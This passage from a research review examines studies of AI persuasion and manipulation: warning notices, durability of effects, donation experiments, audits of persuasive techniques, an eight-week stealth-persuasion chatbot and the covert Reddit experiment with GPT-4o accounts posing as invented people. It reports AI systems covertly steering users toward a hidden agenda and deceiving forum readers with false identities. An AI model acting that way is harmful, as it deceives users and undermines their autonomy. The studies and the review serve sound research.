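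### Whether warnings spoil honest advice

A warning that makes people reject all advice would also reduce manipulation, but they would miss good advice too. Smith and colleagues can't rule this out, because their agent was manipulative in every conversation and they never tested notices on an honest one. They asked participants about their trust in AI assistants in general, before the experiment and again after revealing the hidden incentive. Agreement that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18 on a seven-point scale in the group that saw notices, and hardly changed in the other group (4.60 to 4.54). On the other three questions, trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. It is reasonable to become a little more cautious after talking to a manipulative chatbot, so this isn't strong evidence of harmful distrust.

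Wachowiak and colleagues tested the objection directly, since half of their conversations were with an honest model. In these conversations, the warden reduced by an average of 8.6 percentage points the share of people who chose what the honest model recommended. In the hiring decision, it often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment decision, it encouraged people already worried about the worst case to reject the fund with the best expected return.

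Some of these lost decisions did little harm. When the coding assistant had a good reason to ask for access to a folder, users with a warden often offered to upload the relevant files instead, which is arguably wiser. For the board strategy, people with a warden were more likely to choose the better option even when the model was honest.

Whether this cost is acceptable depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that a share *m* of conversations involve a manipulative model, and that a bad decision caused by manipulation is as harmful as rejecting good advice. The warden then does more good than harm if

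$$35.0\,m > 8.6\,(1 - m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m > \frac{8.6}{43.6} \approx 20\%$$

If only one conversation in a hundred were manipulative, the warden would spoil about 24 good decisions for every bad one it prevented. It would then be worth using only if being manipulated were at least 24 times as harmful as having a good decision spoiled. That is plausible when someone could lose their savings, but not when they might buy the wrong fitness tracker. The 8.6 figure is uncertain because the study was small, but a warden that most people leave switched on would clearly need far fewer false alarms.

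Disclosure can also weaken accurate arguments. Nearly all the claims made by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot were accurate, yet telling people its purpose and instructions roughly halved its effect on their opinions. A smaller opinion shift therefore doesn't by itself show that a warning improved anyone's judgement.

### Awareness and the EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, can protect people from manipulation even when they notice it. Article 5 bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, which work beyond a person's consciousness. Recital 29, which explains the ban, covers people who are aware of a technique but are still deceived by it or can't resist it. A company therefore couldn't make a manipulative chatbot lawful just by adding a notice. But the ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour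 and, as Akbulut and colleagues note, causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Many of the tactics in these experiments probably wouldn't meet those conditions, and researchers can't ethically inflict real harm on participants to test more serious cases.

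## Evidence from outside paid experiments and after they end

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone who had talked to their persuaders to take a follow-up survey. Of the 4,055 people in the policy studies, 2,782 (69%) returned 5 to 10 months after their conversations and rated the same statements again.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
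|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

Both columns cover the same people, so the fall can't be due to persuaded participants dropping out. The models were still 1.5 points more persuasive than humans, but about 85% of their original effect had disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as participants saying what researchers wanted to hear. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but the 11 points that disappeared could include some politeness as well as real persuasion that wore off.

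Effects have held up better in studies that followed up sooner. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. This moved people's views by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points remained five weeks later. A video of a teacher making the same case had almost identical effects (0.35 and 0.20).

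This evidence does not show how people later felt about having been persuaded. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on persuasive AI, describes a colleague who came to the writer's office to argue, left convinced, and decided back at his desk that he had been talked into it. Participants in these experiments may have had similar doubts, but Hackenburg and colleagues report only their later attitudes and donations, not what they later thought of the persuader.

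### Donations

In the charity experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a professional fundraiser or a neutral chatbot, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. Claude's 14.7 pence lead over the fundraisers arose partly because more people donated (6 percentage points more) and partly because those who donated gave larger amounts.

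About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and faced the same choice again. By then, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect. The difference between them was 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

If the effect of persuasion fades, that matters less for a donation than for an opinion, because the charity keeps the money. But the sums were tiny, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, doubts that we can learn much about ordinary giving from decisions about fractions of a pound. People may also give away a bonus they have just received more readily than their own money.

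### Persuasive tactics in everyday answers

Most people who use a chatbot haven't agreed to be persuaded of anything. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined how often models use persuasive techniques when someone only wants information or advice. Their audit worked as follows:

1. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, simple explanations, politics and mental health, and turned each post into a one-sentence question.
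2. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, correcting the AI or arguing with it.
3. One of five models answered, either with minimal instructions or with instructions to be as persuasive as possible. The 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two sets of instructions make 6,000 conversations.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

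The researchers labelled 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts for comparison. The model figures below come from the conversations with minimal instructions.

| Technique | Model replies | Human comments |
|---|---|---|
| At least one technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 4.9% |
| Encouragement | 19.6% | 10.5% |

The persuasive tactics depended more on the subject than on how the simulated user behaved. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement. Humans relied more than language models on negative emotions and personal experience, and only humans made threats.

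The label fits all but three of 7,657 replies, so it can't separate persuasion from ordinary helpfulness. "Logical appeal" was most common (82.0%) in the forum where people ask for simple explanations, and it is hard to explain anything without giving reasons. Poungpeth and colleagues give the example of a chatbot telling a depressed student that over 20 million US adults have had a major depressive episode. They count this as social proof, a technique that relies on what other people do or experience, but it could equally be a kind and relevant fact. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because a long reply has more room for techniques than a short comment.

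Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that people may see the models as objective because the models tend to rely on logic and evidence. The audit can't test this because its users were simulated. It can identify persuasive tactics in the models' replies, but it can't show whether people notice them, feel reassured, pressured or misled by them, or change their opinions.

### A chatbot with an agenda in daily use

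Persuasion psychologist Jacob Teeny worries about influence that people don't expect. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, he imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this kind of unexpected influence with real users.

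Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and had US voters use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for another eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

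| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in ratings of "trying to persuade" | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |
| Increase in ratings of bias | 0.12 standard deviations | 1.28 standard deviations |

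The stealth effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the stealth group never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested questions to the platform. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

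Even after adjustment for how many people encountered a persuasive argument, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so the rarity of such arguments doesn't explain the whole gap. Timing probably explains some of the rest, since attitudes were measured straight after the open conversation but often weeks after a stealth mention.

The ratings are the best evidence so far on what people notice without a warning. People in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. About half of the group met an argument only because of this assignment, so the effect on those people may have been roughly twice what the averages suggest. Velez and colleagues also used a second model to remove clumsy mentions at the end of replies, and persuasion by a company that skipped this step would be easier to notice.

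People were far more likely to notice the open conversation's purpose, yet it changed their views about ten times as much. So a chatbot can have a large effect even when people recognise that it is meant to persuade them, although the effect might have been larger if they hadn't noticed.

The stealth group also said they were less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it (both by 0.11 standard deviations). They trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. But Velez and colleagues paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, so steady use doesn't show that people would have kept using the chatbot without the money. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which could have made them more alert than ordinary users.

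### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

In 2025, it came to light that researchers in Zurich had secretly run an experiment using AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Nobody had agreed to take part. According to Linch, the accounts used GPT-4o and took on false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

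The researchers claimed that the accounts were more successful at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's real users. OpenAI had earlier placed the same model at about the 78th percentile in an internal test, but in that test paid contractors rated the quality of written arguments, and forum users did not have to be persuaded. The researchers scrapped the Reddit study after a public backlash.

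The 98% figure is hard to use for several reasons:

- It is a rank and doesn't show how far anyone's opinion moved. Many forum users write a quick comment without much effort, so outranking them may not require exceptional skill.
- An argument about sexual violence carries more weight from someone who says she has survived it. The result can't separate GPT-4o's arguments from the authority of its invented lives.
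- People on this forum have asked for their minds to be changed, which makes them unusually open to persuasion.

Linch thinks the experiment's lack of ethics makes it more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others won't ask for consent either. That is a fair point about deception in general, but it doesn't correct the flaws in the experiment's measurement, and other researchers have less to check because the study was scrapped.

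The case also provides little evidence of how people perceive a persuasive model. While the accounts were active, readers thought they were responding to people. The backlash came after they learned of the deception, so it shows what people think of being deceived, not whether they had sensed anything wrong. Unlike the complaints about de Wynter and Yuan's debater, an accusation of lying would have been plainly justified here, whether or not the arguments were accurate.

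### How many people will start a conversation

Few people were willing to talk when Yale researchers used Facebook adverts to offer them a dollar to discuss politics with an AI. The adverts reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them exchanged at least two messages, according to 虎嗅网's summary of a feature in *Science*, *AI chatbots are becoming experts at changing people's minds. What's their secret?* (2026).

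In the original test, reported by Chen and colleagues, the advert reached 8,253 people. Of these, 102 (1.2%) sent the chatbot at least one message and 73 (0.9%) sent at least two. An earlier advert that offered no money cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations.

The test shows that it is difficult to recruit strangers through an advert to talk politics with a chatbot. It doesn't show that 99% of people refused, because they saw the advert while looking at something else, and many probably scrolled past without reading it. Others may have suspected a scam. The test also doesn't show that AI put them off, because it had no matching advert for a conversation with a human.

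Chen and colleagues used these results to estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for a video advert. Simon cites the estimate as a sign that persuasion is now cheap. But Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would be as effective in the real world as in their experiment, while the video would be only 1% as effective as it was in the experiment. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would cut the video's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter and make the chatbot much more expensive than the video.

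### The dispute over real-world influence

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over to politics. Tadepalli calls experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have already agreed to pay attention, whereas a canvasser has to stop people from closing the door. The main evidence comes from the November 2026 US midterm elections and foreign influence campaigns.

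Some campaigns have used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes one run by a West Virginia Democrat who wanted voters to feel heard. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 1,000 voters, that is 17 replies and two or three long conversations. But the policy conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, so more than two or three people may have talked for long enough to be persuaded.

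Tadepalli's other evidence is less direct. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But an advert made with AI can't answer objections, so its failure is weak evidence about conversation. Polls also miss for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a small gain from AI. The influence campaigns also had little success. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. These scores show that using AI doesn't guarantee a campaign an audience, but they don't measure whether it persuades the people it reaches.

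Linch reaches a similar conclusion with less certainty, placing current AI between the typical person and the typical professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and holding attention. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments in contrived settings. Simon also expects several bottlenecks to limit AI's influence. He considers persuasiveness the "easy" part, getting someone's attention difficult, and changing a view they already hold harder still.

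On the other side of the dispute, 虎嗅网 points out that many people now choose to ask chatbots about current events, so nobody has to recruit them with an advert. If a few assistants become the usual route to news, shopping and political information, even a small effect per conversation could give the companies that own them considerable power. Hackenburg and colleagues add that these companies could influence debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

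How much this matters depends on how often politics comes up. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude during one week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Requests for voting recommendations were rare, but a company that wanted to shift opinion on broad issues, and not just win votes, would have many opportunities, about 57,500 in every million conversations.

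Repeated use is the least tested part of the argument. Weekly surveys in Velez and colleagues' experiment showed no sign that the stealth effect grew over time. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasive arguments encountered more than twice as many as those whose conversations offered the fewest (1.87 compared with 0.78), but were no more persuaded. However, two brief mentions in eight weeks is very little exposure, and no experiment here has had people return repeatedly to an openly persuasive model over months.

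Sceptics are probably right that today's models have not swung elections, because too few people enter the kind of conversation that persuades. This does not undermine the experimental results for people who do enter one. Velez and colleagues found, in the same sample of voters, that few people entered such conversations and that the conversations could persuade those who did.

### People who leave and are not counted

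Ratings tend to leave out the opinions of people who hate arguing with chatbots. These people are unlikely to sign up for an experiment about it, and outside an experiment they can close the window.

Suppose that 100 people start talking to a persuasive chatbot and 30 of them dislike it. If 24 of those 30 leave early, along with 14 of the other 70, only six of the 62 who remain dislike it. In a survey at the end, about 10% would say they disliked the chatbot, compared with 30% of those who started. The survey would probably also overstate the average opinion shift, since people who leave in irritation are unlikely to have been persuaded.

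Each kind of evidence misses different people.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show about perception | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paid conversation | How most people who start a conversation rate the persuader | People who would never sign up |
| Follow-up survey | Whether opinions last, and later feelings if researchers ask | People who don't return |
| Weeks of everyday use | Whether users notice an agenda without a warning | People who gave up before the experiment began |
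| Covert posting | Whether people respond to arguments they think are human | Readers who stayed silent |
| Audit of text | Which tactics a user could encounter | All real users |
| Adverts and campaign texts | How many people start and continue | The reasons of everyone who ignored them |

Public complaints have the opposite bias. The backlash over the r/changemyview experiment came from people who cared enough to object, and there is no record of those who didn't mind.

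There is little evidence on who leaves these conversations early, but it is somewhat reassuring. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second study, participants could end the conversation after two turns. They stayed for an average of 6.5 turns with the unconstrained models and 4.7 with the coached debaters. Slow human replies don't explain the difference, because people also stayed for 6.4 turns with models held to human speed and length. Conversations with the unconstrained models were no shorter than those with the slowed models, which suggests that fast, long replies didn't drive many people away.

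However, these people had chosen to take part for money. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that paid survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through the adverts. Of the 102 people who answered the paid advert, 29 stopped after a single message. Nobody asked them why, but they may have been bored, busy, suspicious or annoyed by the chatbot.
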